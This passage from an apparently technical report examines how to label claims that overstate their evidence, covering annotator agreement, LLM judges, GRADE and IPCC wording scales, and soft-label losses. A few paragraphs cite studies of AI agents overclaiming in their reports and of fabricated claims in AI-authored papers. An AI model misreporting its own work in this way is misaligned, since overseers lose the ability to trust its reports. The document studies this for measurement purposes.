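The remedy is to give annotators a third option. Whether they should use it depends on how much of the evidence they have seen.

| What the annotator finds | Label |
|---|---|
| The evidence is strong enough for the claim, and nothing seen counts against it | Warranted |
| The evidence falls short, and the annotator has seen the whole evidence base | Overstated |
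| The evidence falls short, and it shows that the rest of the base can't make up the difference | Overstated |
| The evidence falls short, and the missing part might make up the difference | Cannot tell |

The third row covers a passage such as "no trial has included men", which rules out a warranted claim about all adults, whatever other evidence there is. If the evidence base is a single passage, the annotator has seen all of it, so the possibility of relevant studies elsewhere is no reason to answer "cannot tell". That possibility often is a reason when the evidence base is a whole paper and the annotator has seen only five paragraphs of it.

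Several fact-checking systems already make a similar distinction. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests encyclopedia entries written by a language model, tells its judge to answer "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not mention the point. Without this rule, a naive judge treats a missing mention as refutation and labels too many claims false. *Peerify* (2026) checks reviewers' claims about a manuscript and separates those the manuscript contradicts from those it can't resolve. *AppliedScientist* (2026) includes an "unverifiable" verdict, with no penalty, for details that may have been in a table or figure lost when software converted the paper to text.

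Merging the labels "cannot tell" and "unsupported" can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues examined papers from Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are the main authors. The table shows the verdicts on claims from accepted and rejected papers.

| | Verified | Could not verify | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% |
| Rejected papers | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% |

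The rejected papers had a far higher rate of fabrication. But counting every unverified claim as unsupported would make the accepted papers look worse, at 80 percent compared with 70 percent for the rejected ones. To prevent this mistake, the instructions bar judges from treating missing code alone as proof of fabrication. Judges can still be wrong. Codex, an agent the researchers tested and decided not to use, disagreed with human experts on 88 of the fabrications it reported. In 54 of those cases, the experts thought there was too little evidence to decide.

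A third label also gives a judge a way to avoid hard cases. With the small collections, the system tested by Pavlíček and colleagues answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18, rules meant to catch unjustified verdicts overrode its verdict. One claim denied that Labor Day can honour workers' contributions to their country. The model found the passage that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

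Judges can also use the label too rarely. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) took 300 claims and replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. The models should have declined to give a verdict, but both single models and a procedure with several roles gave one on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been true, because models remember facts from their training. But the evidence supplied did not justify them, and a label is supposed to reflect that evidence.

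A larger model does not necessarily use the "cannot tell" label better. With the relevant evidence restored, a model with 27 billion parameters declined far more often than a smaller one from the same family, and was right on 156 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller one. Before relying on a judge's "cannot tell" labels, developers should test the judge on the same claims twice, once with all the necessary evidence and once with that evidence removed.

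## Can people and models judge warrant reliably?

People have had mixed results on tasks related to judging whether evidence is strong enough for a claim. When Belem and colleagues asked which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25. In *RIGOURATE*, agreement between people's ratings and the model panel's scores was 0.62. Two newer tests reached higher agreement by giving annotators a narrower task, comparing both a claim and a stronger version of it against the same short piece of evidence.

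### People agree when the question is narrow

For ForceBench, Wang and colleagues had two research assistants separately review every candidate pair of cautious and stronger claims, in five steps:

1. Mark the shortest part of the passage that settles how strong a claim it supports.
2. Decide whether that part supports the cautious claim.
3. Check that the stronger claim keeps the same subject, event, source and question.
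4. Decide whether the stronger claim goes beyond the passage in one main respect.
5. Name that respect (relation, certainty, scope, time or number), rate how serious the mismatch is, and write a corrected claim.

Annotators could count only the passage as evidence for a claim. One passage said that men "may have been" more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362, so the claim that they were more susceptible would fail even if an annotator knew of burial records that proved it.

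The assistants also rejected pairs that mixed several kinds of strengthening with no main one, that needed outside knowledge, or for which no part of the passage clearly settled the matter.

Before the assistants discussed their disagreements, their kappa on whether to accept a pair was 0.78. That is good agreement, but the form showed them which claim was supposed to be too strong, with a draft explanation of why. It is easier to approve a suggested answer than to reach it alone. Most of the cases were also clear. The annotators rated the mismatch as subtle in only 32 of the 198 pairs in the final test set.

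In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FABSCORE, showed three annotators two versions of a scientific sentence in random order, along with the evidence. The annotators did not know which version a model had edited. They had to say which version claimed more than the evidence supports, or that neither did, and quote the words that went too far. Across 478 pairs, any two annotators gave the same answer 85 percent of the time on average, and kappa was again 0.78.

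Much of the remaining disagreement arose because nobody had told the annotators whether a more precise description counts as a stronger claim. In one batch of 46 pairs, the edit was meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, for example by describing a substance more precisely. One annotator thought the extra detail changed the claim in 32 of the pairs, while the other two almost never did. The same annotator agreed with the others 88 percent of the time on the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues left these edits out of their results.

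People can therefore judge warrant fairly reliably when two versions of a claim differ in one respect and the instructions cover that difference. A claim in a real summary has no second version to compare it with, so people probably agree less about whether it is warranted.

The blind labels also offer a rough check on the synthetic recipe. In 288 of the pairs, a model had edited a sentence to make it claim more than its evidence supports. The recipe would label all 288 edited sentences "overstated", but 42 of them (15 percent) did not get that label from a majority of annotators. The share was 17 percent for edits that removed a hedge and 42 percent for edits that turned a single observation into a general rule. For many edits in the last group, the annotators thought the claim's strength had not changed.

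These figures can't substitute for *a*, the share of pairs in which both claims are warranted. The first model edited sentences that were supposed to match their evidence exactly, and a second model had already discarded some of the pairs. Under the instructions, removing a hedge also counted as widening a claim, even when it added nothing new. An annotator who took this literally could call an unhedged sentence overstated without weighing the evidence, which would make the recipe look better than it is.

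### How the question changes a model's answer

Wang and colleagues tested four model judges on the 198 pairs: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. Each request contained one passage and one claim, so no judge saw the two versions side by side. The researchers then compared the two scores. Their main measure is the *violation rate*, the share of pairs in which the stronger claim scores as high as the warranted one or higher:

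violation rate = (pairs with score(stronger) ≥ score(warranted)) / (all pairs).

With the ordinary prompt, the judge decided whether the passage supports the claim. "Fully supported" counted as 1, "partially supported" as 0.5 and anything else as 0. With another prompt, the judge identified the strongest claim that the passage warrants, then decided whether the given claim exceeds it. The given claim scored 1 if it did not and 0 otherwise.

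| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Four judges, ordinary support prompt | 47.2% |
| Four judges, asked about strength of warrant | 24.5% |
| The same, without naming the five dimensions | 24.5% |
| Four judges, irrelevant rubric | 50.9% |
| Counting shared words | 32.8% |
| Hand-written word check | 23.2% |

Asking the four judges about strength halved the failures, and every judge improved. A developer who asks a model only whether a source "supports" a claim will miss many overstatements that the same model could have found.

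The two control prompts help explain the improvement. The strength prompt worked equally well when it no longer named the five dimensions that Wang and colleagues had used to build the test, so the improvement did not depend on telling the judges what to look for. The irrelevant rubric listed criteria such as the authority of the source, the clarity of the writing and the placement of the citation. Judges did slightly worse with it than with the ordinary prompt, so a longer list of criteria is not enough. The judges did better because the strength prompt asked whether the passage supported the claim at its full strength.

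The hand-written check is the word-comparing program described earlier, and its low violation rate shows that many pairs contain a visible clue. It did worst where the clue was harder to spot, failing on 43.6 percent of pairs about time and 35 percent of pairs about numbers. A method that only matches words can therefore score well on ForceBench, so a developer would need harder cases to show that a judge is weighing evidence.

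Counting shared words also beat the judges under the ordinary prompt, but that comparison is less fair. A judge with three possible scores often gives two claims the same score, which rarely happens with a word count because it can take many values.

### Why ties count as failures

Nearly all the failures under the strength prompt were ties. Four judges each compared 198 pairs, for a total of 792 comparisons, and ranked 598 correctly. Each score is 0 or 1, so the average gap between the two scores equals the share of pairs that the judges ranked correctly minus the share that they ranked backwards. Wang and colleagues report an average gap of 0.754, which corresponds to 597 of 792, so a judge passed the stronger claim and flagged the warranted one in only one comparison. The other 193 failures were ties, which include any replies that the researchers' software couldn't read.

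In a tie, the judge either passed both claims or flagged both, so one of its two labels was right. If all the replies were readable, the judges gave 195 wrong labels out of 1,584, or about 12 percent. For someone who wants labels, this error rate is more informative and more encouraging than the 24.5 percent violation rate. But the published totals do not separate the two kinds of tie, so it is unclear whether a critic trained on the judges' mistakes would be more likely to miss overstatements or to flag warranted claims.

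Counting a tie as a failure is correct on ForceBench only because the annotators removed every pair whose stronger claim was supported. If several large trials support both "The drug probably reduces migraine days" and "The drug reduces migraine days", a judge should pass both. A tie is also correct when both claims are overstated, since a judge should flag both.

The measure would therefore be misleading on pairs taken directly from the recipe. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, both claims are warranted in 200 pairs and both are overstated in 100. A judge that gave every claim the correct yes-or-no label would tie on those 300 pairs and have a violation rate of 30 percent, while a perfect hedge detector would have a rate of zero.

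For the same reason, ForceBench can't show whether a judge's labels are better than the recipe's. It contains only pairs that the recipe labels correctly, so the recipe would make no mistakes on it. If the four judges also made mistakes on 12 percent of claims in the example of 1,000 pairs, they would do only slightly better than the recipe, which gets 15 percent wrong. Nobody has measured the judges' error rate on the 300 pairs that matter most for that comparison.

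### Edits that judges miss

Chen and colleagues tested judges with two kinds of edit. The first kind made a claim too strong for its evidence, so a good judge should change its verdict. The second changed only the formatting, style or clause order, so the verdict should stay the same. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass every test of the second kind, and one that changes it after any edit would pass every test of the first.

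Seven models, mostly small or cheap, graded each sentence on a scale. For each model, the researchers chose a cut-off between "acceptable" and "overstated" that kept the verdict the same for at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. With these cut-offs, the models on average changed their verdicts on only 32 percent of the strengthening edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with 56 percent, and Llama 4 Scout did worst with 9 percent.

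The next table gives the results by type of edit. The researchers tested the judges only on edits that most annotators had confirmed as overstatements.

| Edit | Confirmed by people | Judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the claim to another field | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| Strengthens a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
| Drops the conditions of the study | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
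| Turns one observation into a general rule | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| Adds an intensifier ("substantially") | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |

Judges were worst at noticing removed hedges, the edit the synthetic recipe relies on most. All seven models responded more to edits that made a claim cover more cases than to edits that made it more certain or dropped its conditions, although for one model the difference was tiny. Length does not seem to explain the pattern. In ForceBench, judges given the ordinary prompt also found changes in certainty harder than changes from a link to a cause.

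The 32 percent probably understates what the models detect. A model may give the stronger sentence a slightly worse grade that still falls on the same side of the cut-off, especially if it uses only a few grades. GLM-4.7 Flash, for example, used so few that only two cut-offs were workable. The ForceBench judges were also more capable and were given a prompt about strength of warrant, so these results are more a reason to doubt cheap judges than the best ones. But cheap judges are the obvious choice for labelling hundreds of thousands of claims.

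### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Some model judges give very consistent answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents reviewed sets of files and reported on their work. For the 774 runs in which the agent had not covered everything, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or explicitly claimed full coverage. The researchers repeated each judgement eight times with identical input.

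All eight verdicts agreed in 705 of 774 runs (91 percent), and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. In 43 of the other 69 runs, the verdicts split over whether a report had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap. People also find this distinction hard, because a reader may take silence about a gap to mean there was none.

Repeating a judgement shows how much of it is random, but a judge can also make the same mistake every time. Chen and colleagues tested seven models and found that, when asked to grade the same sentence again, Llama 4 Scout gave the same grade 97 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41 percent. Yet Haiku was the best of the seven at noticing overstatement and Llama was the worst, so choosing between them by consistency would have meant choosing the less accurate judge.

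Averaging several readings can remove some of the random error. In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, one model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly when it read the evidence once. When it read the same passages five times in different orders, its majority verdict was correct on 196. The gain is useful but small, because most of the model's mistakes remained.

### Grading the evidence from the claim alone

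A model might also contain information about the strength of evidence that its answers don't express. Tayebi Arasteh looked for such information in 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The test used 20,611 clinical claims, each with one of four evidence grades from "high" to "very low". The models received the claims without the studies behind them.

Tayebi Arasteh compared asking each model for a grade with training a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads.

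The classifier's results in the table are *AUROC* values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), averaged over the four grades. The AUROC for "high" is the percentage of random pairs, each with one claim graded "high" and one graded otherwise, in which the classifier gives the "high" claim the higher score for "high". Guessing gives 50, and a perfect classifier gets 100.

| How the grade was predicted | AUROC |
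|---|---|
| From the words in the claim | 78.9 |
| From activations (median of 22 models) | 71.8 |
| From activations, tested on an unfamiliar grading system | 52.0 |

The models' stated grades were no better than guesses. The typical model chose the correct grade about 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking at random among the four grades. Showing the models eight graded examples first did not help. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave no usable answers because they either gave nearly every claim the same grade or did not follow the required format.

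The activations contained information that the models did not express, but most of it came from vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and word fragments predicted the grades better than any model's activations did, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. The main clues were probably topic and style, because for most grades the claims came mainly from one or two sources, each with its own way of phrasing them. On a source it had not seen in training, the classifier did little better than chance. Hedges were not the main clue, since a classifier that used hedging, length and word frequency did much worse than the activations.

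The models' failure to state the grades is unsurprising. About 96 percent of the graded claims report the result of a single trial, and their grades depend on how the trial's automatically estimated risk of bias ranked against that of the other trials in the collection. Nobody could work that out from a sentence such as "The drug lowered blood pressure". The classifier chose the right grade for about 47 percent of the test claims, slightly below the 48.5 percent it would have got right by answering "low" every time.

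For labelling, the study is mostly a reason not to ask a model how well supported a claim is without giving it the evidence. Reading the answer from the model's activations would not solve the problem, because the labels would largely reflect the claims' vocabulary, and a critic trained on them would learn the same shortcut. The study does not test judges that can read the evidence, as those in ForceBench can.

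It is also limited to small or older open models, such as Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. Prediction from activations did not improve with size. Within one family, the score fell from 75.7 for the smallest model to 70.4 for one more than twenty times larger. The strongest current models may contain information about many of the trials behind such claims and could do better, but outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment with activations on them because their makers do not release the weights.

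One result supports keeping warrant separate from truth. Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims whose evidence grades were unrelated to their truth. On these claims, the activation pattern that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance.

### How the choice of checker moves the labels

Even when a model is given the evidence, someone must choose which model to use. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments. They split answers into short claims and checked 2,000 of these against the comments using both MiniCheck, a model built for this kind of task, and GPT-4o-mini with a prompt.

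MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini had access to the same three groups of comments: those quoted in the answer, others listed as sources, and the eight most similar comments from the threads that the system had found but not used. MiniCheck found no support in any group for 28.8 percent of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0 percent.

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported |
|---|---|---|
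| MiniCheck: unsupported | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| MiniCheck: supported | 2.3% | 68.9% |

If a developer used these verdicts as labels, the training set would contain 576 unsupported claims with MiniCheck and 220 with GPT-4o-mini. Much of the gap seems to come from MiniCheck being stricter, since it also flagged 79 percent of the claims that GPT-4o-mini flagged. But strictness does not explain all of it, because the kappa between the two checkers was 0.42 for the comments quoted in the answers and only 0.09 for the unused ones, where any support was probably less direct.

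Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as correct. The audit included no human labels for these claims to show which checker was closer. The comparison between topics was more consistent, because both checkers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance. Either checker could therefore be used to find the topics with the worst problems, but not to label each claim. As with the quotes from medical guidelines, "unsupported" also covers points that a claim adds.

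The prompt also affects how strict a judge is. Zhang and colleagues told their judge of medical claims to choose the less favourable verdict whenever it could not decide between two. This suits a safety check, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. But if a developer uses the same judge to label training data, it will push every borderline claim towards "overstated". Telling the judge to give claims the benefit of the doubt would push them the other way on the same evidence.

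Developers might try to avoid the choice by keeping only the claims on which two checkers agree, but in the Reddit audit this would discard 448 of the 2,000 claims, or 22 percent. Many of these would be borderline cases, which a critic most needs to learn. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

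It would be more useful to have people label a random sample of the disputed claims and a smaller sample of the undisputed ones. Labels on the disputed claims show which checker is too strict or too lenient, and labels on the undisputed ones can reveal mistakes both checkers make.

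## Should the label be yes or no, an ordering, or a graded score?

Many of the claims that divide annotators are borderline, and a yes-or-no label treats them like clear cases. A critic could instead learn from, for example, a score between 0 and 1 or a ranking of two versions of a claim. Choosing among these labels requires being clear about what it means for wording to fit the evidence. Researchers often call this fit "calibration", but they use the word in two ways.

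### Two meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. Wording has this *frequency calibration* if, for example, claims containing "probably" turn out true at the rate that "probably" stands for. Li uses "calibration" to mean that a claim's wording matches the strength of its evidence, which is *evidential calibration*.

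A writer's hedges can be accurate on average without matching the evidence for each claim. Suppose a writer puts "probably" in 100 claims about drugs. Strong trials support 50 of them, and 48 of those turn out true. The other 50 rest on weak evidence, and 22 of those turn out true. In total, 70 percent of the claims are true, which is a reasonable rate for "probably". But the writer has ignored the differences in evidence, so the 50 claims backed by strong trials are worded too weakly and the other 50 too strongly.

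Wording can also match the evidence but fail to predict which findings will last. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system that rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether these ratings predict which estimates stay stable as new studies appear. It used stability as the test because researchers rarely know a treatment's true effect.

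In an earlier survey, 208 experts predicted how often estimates with each rating would remain stable. They expected at least 86 percent of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but only 71 to 76 percent did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected at most 33 percent of very-low-certainty estimates to remain stable, but at least 54 percent did. Moderate-certainty estimates matched their expectations.

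The sample contained only 17 high-certainty estimates, so the shortfall is two or three and could be chance. The result for very low certainty is harder to dismiss as chance. An estimate can also stay stable without being true, if later studies repeat the same mistakes. Still, a reviewer could have followed GRADE's rules exactly and misled readers who took the ratings as forecasts.

A label for a single claim has to rest on evidential calibration, because a frequency such as "70 percent true" can only describe a group of claims. But frequencies can show that a scale needs adjusting. If many medical findings rated "high" kept changing, the scale should require more evidence before anyone states a finding without a hedge.

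### The gap between a claim and its evidence

Evidential calibration suggests a simple score. As before, let *s* be the strength of the claim and *w* the strongest wording that the evidence supports. Then

gap = *s* − *w*.

A positive gap means the claim is overstated, a gap of zero means it is exactly as strong as the evidence supports, and a clearly negative gap means it is understated.

The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) used 800 texts that people had rated to train models to rate how assertive a text sounds. Such a rating could serve as *s*, but before subtracting "moderate evidence" from an assertiveness of 7 out of 10, someone has to decide how much evidence a 7 requires. Ghafouri and colleagues compared assertiveness with a language model's internal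 certainty, so their work does not settle this.

Li defines a similar gap as the support a claim requires minus the support it has, but treats this single number only as a diagnostic because strength on one dimension can hide weakness on another. Suppose a claim requires 2 points for establishing a cause and 1 for covering a broad population, and the evidence provides 1 and 3. The total gap is 3 − 4 = −1, so the claim looks warranted even though the evidence does not establish the cause. Under Li's definitions, a positive gap always means overstatement, but a negative gap does not guarantee that the claim is warranted. A labeller can avoid this problem by recording a gap for each dimension and flagging the claim if any of them is positive. As with the blood pressure drug, the support on every dimension must come from evidence for the same claim.

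### GRADE's wording as a scale

Medicine already has a scale, GRADE, that pairs wording with evidence. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists the five considerations that GRADE's ratings depend on: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Indirectness means that the studies covered somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the claim. Publication bias means that unfavourable results may have stayed unpublished.

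*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) recommends standard sentences for each rating. The table applies them to the migraine drug and numbers the levels from 0 to 3.

| Certainty of the evidence | Recommended wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces migraine days. | 3 |
| Moderate | The drug probably (or likely) reduces migraine days. | 2 |
| Low | The drug may reduce migraine days, or: The evidence suggests the drug reduces migraine days. | 1 |
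| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on migraine days. | 0 |

In the migraine example, several large, consistent trials would normally rate as high on this scale, and trials with some limitations as moderate. One small, flawed trial might lose one level for its size and another for its flaws, which would leave it at low. The next table gives the gap for all six combinations.

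| Evidence | "Probably reduces" (*s* = 2) | "Reduces" (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (*w* = 3) | −1: understated by one level | 0: matches the evidence |
| Moderate (*w* = 2) | 0: matches the evidence | +1: overstated |
| Weak (*w* = 1) | +1: overstated | +2: overstated by two levels |

The synthetic recipe labels "reduces" as overstated in every row, although the gap for "reduces" ranges from 0 to 2. If the small trial had worse flaws, its rating would fall to very low and both gaps in the last row would grow by one.

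The numbers give only a ranking. A gap of 2 is worse than a gap of 1, but GRADE doesn't imply that it is twice as bad. Santesso and colleagues also describe certainty as a continuum and let reviewers choose the wording from either level when the evidence falls near the boundary between them. A claim one level too strong may therefore be a clear overstatement or a reasonable choice, depending on where the evidence lies within its level.

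Labellers also need to check which finding a rating applies to. Suppose large, consistent trials show that the drug makes no difference to migraine days. The rating is high, but the recommended wording is "results in little to no difference". A labeller who set *w* to 3 from the rating alone would accept "The drug reduces migraine days". *Nutrimedia*, a website that evaluates nutrition claims for the public, avoids this mistake by combining certainty with direction. High-certainty evidence makes a claim "true" or "false", moderate evidence makes it "probably" one or the other, low evidence makes it "possibly" so, and very low evidence leaves it "uncertain". These verdicts could be converted into gaps, so that an unhedged claim with the verdict "probably true", for example, is one level too strong.

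GRADE's sentences express the size of an effect as well as its certainty. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that lowers the risk of hip fracture by 16 percent. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise have a fracture within a year, the treatment prevents about 3 of those fractures, and if 200 would, it prevents 32. Most people would call the first effect small, so the right wording for it is "reduces fractures slightly". Deleting "slightly" would overstate the effect however certain the evidence is, but the gap in certainty would stay the same.

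### Words that mean different things to different readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales where GRADE has one. Its *Technical Summary* distinguishes *confidence*, which depends on the evidence and on how far it agrees, from *likelihood*, which is a probability. Confidence is given in words such as "high" or "medium", while the words for likelihood have numerical definitions. Verma, Howgego and Padma list "likely" as more than 66 percent, "very likely" as more than 90 percent and "about as likely as not" as 33 to 66 percent.

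GRADE uses "probably" to express only how certain the evidence is, while the IPCC uses "likely" to give a probability. Strong evidence can support a middling probability. For example, after ten thousand tosses of a coin, someone can have very strong evidence that heads is about as likely as not. A labeller who applied GRADE's scale to a climate report would therefore mistake some well-supported probabilities for weak evidence.

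The IPCC's separation is less clear in practice. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with statistical methods that define probability in incompatible ways. It concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis. If so, "likely" does not imply that at least two thirds of the findings given that label will come true. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of IPCC reports, notes complaints that authors apply the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between them are unclear.

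Readers also disagree with writers, and with one another, about what probability terms mean. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Lay readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Juanchich (2020) cites earlier research showing that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others a 50 percent chance.

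GRADE's words have similar problems. In the survey by Santesso and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents rejected "suggests" as wording for low certainty, and some complained that "may" could mean "may or may not". Both words stayed on the recommended list. *How to report the effects of an intervention*, from Cochrane's health systems group (EPOC), acknowledges that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different people, but still tells reviewers to use such words unless certainty is high.

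Holst, Woloshin and colleagues tested the effect on readers in two randomised trials (*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, 2025). Each participant read one of several summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The table shows how many correctly understood the uncertainty about the benefit.

| Description of the uncertainty | United States | Norway |
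|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE's wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also helped readers recognise whether there was enough evidence. The trials were inconclusive about whether GRADE's wording helped with this, so it may have a small benefit that they could not detect. Most American readers misunderstood the uncertainty whichever version they saw.

A developer can't leave the strength of "likely" or "may" to each annotator's instinct. If one annotator reads "may" as a mild hedge and another reads it as an admission of ignorance, they will disagree about a claim even when they agree about its evidence. Printing the scale for these words beside each claim removes that source of disagreement, but the label then means "overstated on this scale", so a claim that passes can still mislead a reader who has never seen the scale.

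### Four possible targets

Once they have a scale, annotators can record their judgement as a yes-or-no label, a soft label, an ordering or the strongest wording the evidence allows. A *soft label* is a training target between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who call a claim overstated. The table shows what annotators might record for the migraine pair under each option, using invented soft labels. Where a cell has two entries, the first is for "probably reduces" and the second is for "reduces".

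| Evidence | Overstated? | Soft label | More overstated | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No, no | 0.0, 0.1 | Neither | "Reduces" |
| Moderate | No, yes | 0.1, 0.8 | "Reduces" | "Probably reduces" |
| Weak | Yes, yes | 0.7, 1.0 | "Reduces" | "May reduce" |

A yes-or-no label is the easiest to explain and to check. But it doesn't show how far a claim goes beyond its evidence, so a slight overstatement gets the same label as a wild exaggeration. When a claim is close to the limit of what its evidence supports, a tiny difference in the evidence can reverse the label.

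### How a soft label changes training

Suppose the evidence for "The drug reduces migraine days" falls between moderate and strong, and three of ten annotators call the claim overstated. A majority vote gives a label of 0, meaning "not overstated", while the soft label is 0.3. If the critic's score is *q* and the label is *t*, the usual training loss is

loss = −*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*).

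Training changes the critic to make this number smaller. The table gives the loss for four possible scores. The last column shows the label that the synthetic recipe would assign.

| Critic's score | Majority label, 0 | Soft label, 0.3 | Recipe's label, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 3.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.64 | 0.11 |

Under the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 0, so the critic learns to give a near-certain score to a claim that divided the annotators. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.3, but still above zero because no single score can match all ten votes. The formula is a weighted average of the losses for labels 1 and 0, so training on 0.3 has the same effect as training on the ten votes separately.

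However, a soft label of 0.3 could mean that three annotators in ten see an overstatement, or that all ten see a slight one. *RIGOURATE*'s scores average eight models' ratings of degree, so they mix disagreement between models with the size of the overstatement. Annotators may also have seen only part of the evidence, so "cannot tell" should remain a separate label and not become 0.5.

Soft labels also can't fix the synthetic recipe. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 80 percent of the strengthened claims and 10 percent of the originals were overstated. A developer who knew this could label every strengthened claim 0.8 and every original 0.1. A critic that learned these labels would have perfect frequency calibration on similar data, because 80 percent of the claims it scored 0.8 would be overstated, as would 10 percent of those it scored 0.1. It would still be a hedge detector, since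 each score would depend only on whether someone had edited the claim.

### Why an ordering must allow ties

People often find it easier to compare two texts than to score one, so an ordering looks like an attractive target. But the right ordering depends on what the annotator has to compare. With strong evidence for the migraine drug, three similar questions have different answers:

- **Which claim is stronger?** "Reduces". The answer is the same whatever the evidence, so a critic can learn it from the wording alone.
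- **Which claim is more overstated?** Neither, because both are warranted.
- **Which claim describes the evidence better?** "Reduces", because "probably reduces" is understated.

A developer training a critic of overstatement needs to ask the second question. If the developer instead assumes that the strengthened claim is always worse, the critic will learn to penalise that claim even when the evidence is strong and the claim describes it better.

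Let *d* be the critic's overstatement score for the strengthened claim minus its score for the original, on a scale without fixed limits. A common loss for a forced ordering is

ln(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>).

It is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when *d* is 3, so training always pushes the scores further apart. For a tie, the developer can average the losses for the two possible orders:

½ ln(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) + ½ ln(1 + e<sup>*d*</sup>).

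The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when *d* is 3. This trains the critic to give a claim the same overstatement score with or without "probably" when the trials are strong.

When two claims are both overstated, an ordering can show which is worse, but yes-or-no labels can't. With weak evidence, for example, "reduces" is two levels too strong and "probably reduces" is one. However, an ordering doesn't show where overstatement begins, so a critic that ranked every pair correctly would still have no basis for deciding which claims to flag. The critic also needs some claims with yes-or-no labels or scores.

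### Labelling the strongest wording

An annotator can also ignore the claim's own wording at first and choose the strongest wording that the evidence supports, which records *w* directly. That one judgement then labels every version of the claim, including any written later.

Asking annotators for the strongest warranted wording also produces soft labels. Suppose ten annotators read the borderline migraine trials. Seven choose "reduces", two choose "probably reduces" and one chooses "may reduce". The soft label for each wording is the share of annotators who think it goes too far, which is 0.3 for "reduces", 0.1 for "probably reduces" and 0 for "may reduce". A weaker wording can never get a higher label than a stronger one, which could happen if different annotators judged each wording separately.

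This target is the most informative of the four, but it is also the hardest to annotate. Annotators have to weigh all the evidence, and even trained reviewers disagree about the result. When pairs of researchers rated the 160 bodies of evidence in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, their agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Some bodies of evidence also support more than one strongest claim, as with the blood pressure drug, and the annotator would have to list them all.

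The method also needs a scale that annotators accept, and few fields outside medicine and climate science have one. Where one exists, developers should collect the strongest wording the evidence supports and calculate the other targets from it. In other fields, combining several annotators' yes-or-no votes into soft labels is more practical.

### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

Collecting any of these labels takes a lot of work, and deriving them from a model's own confidence would be easier. Two training methods make models express confidence more accurately, but neither compares a claim with an evidence base.

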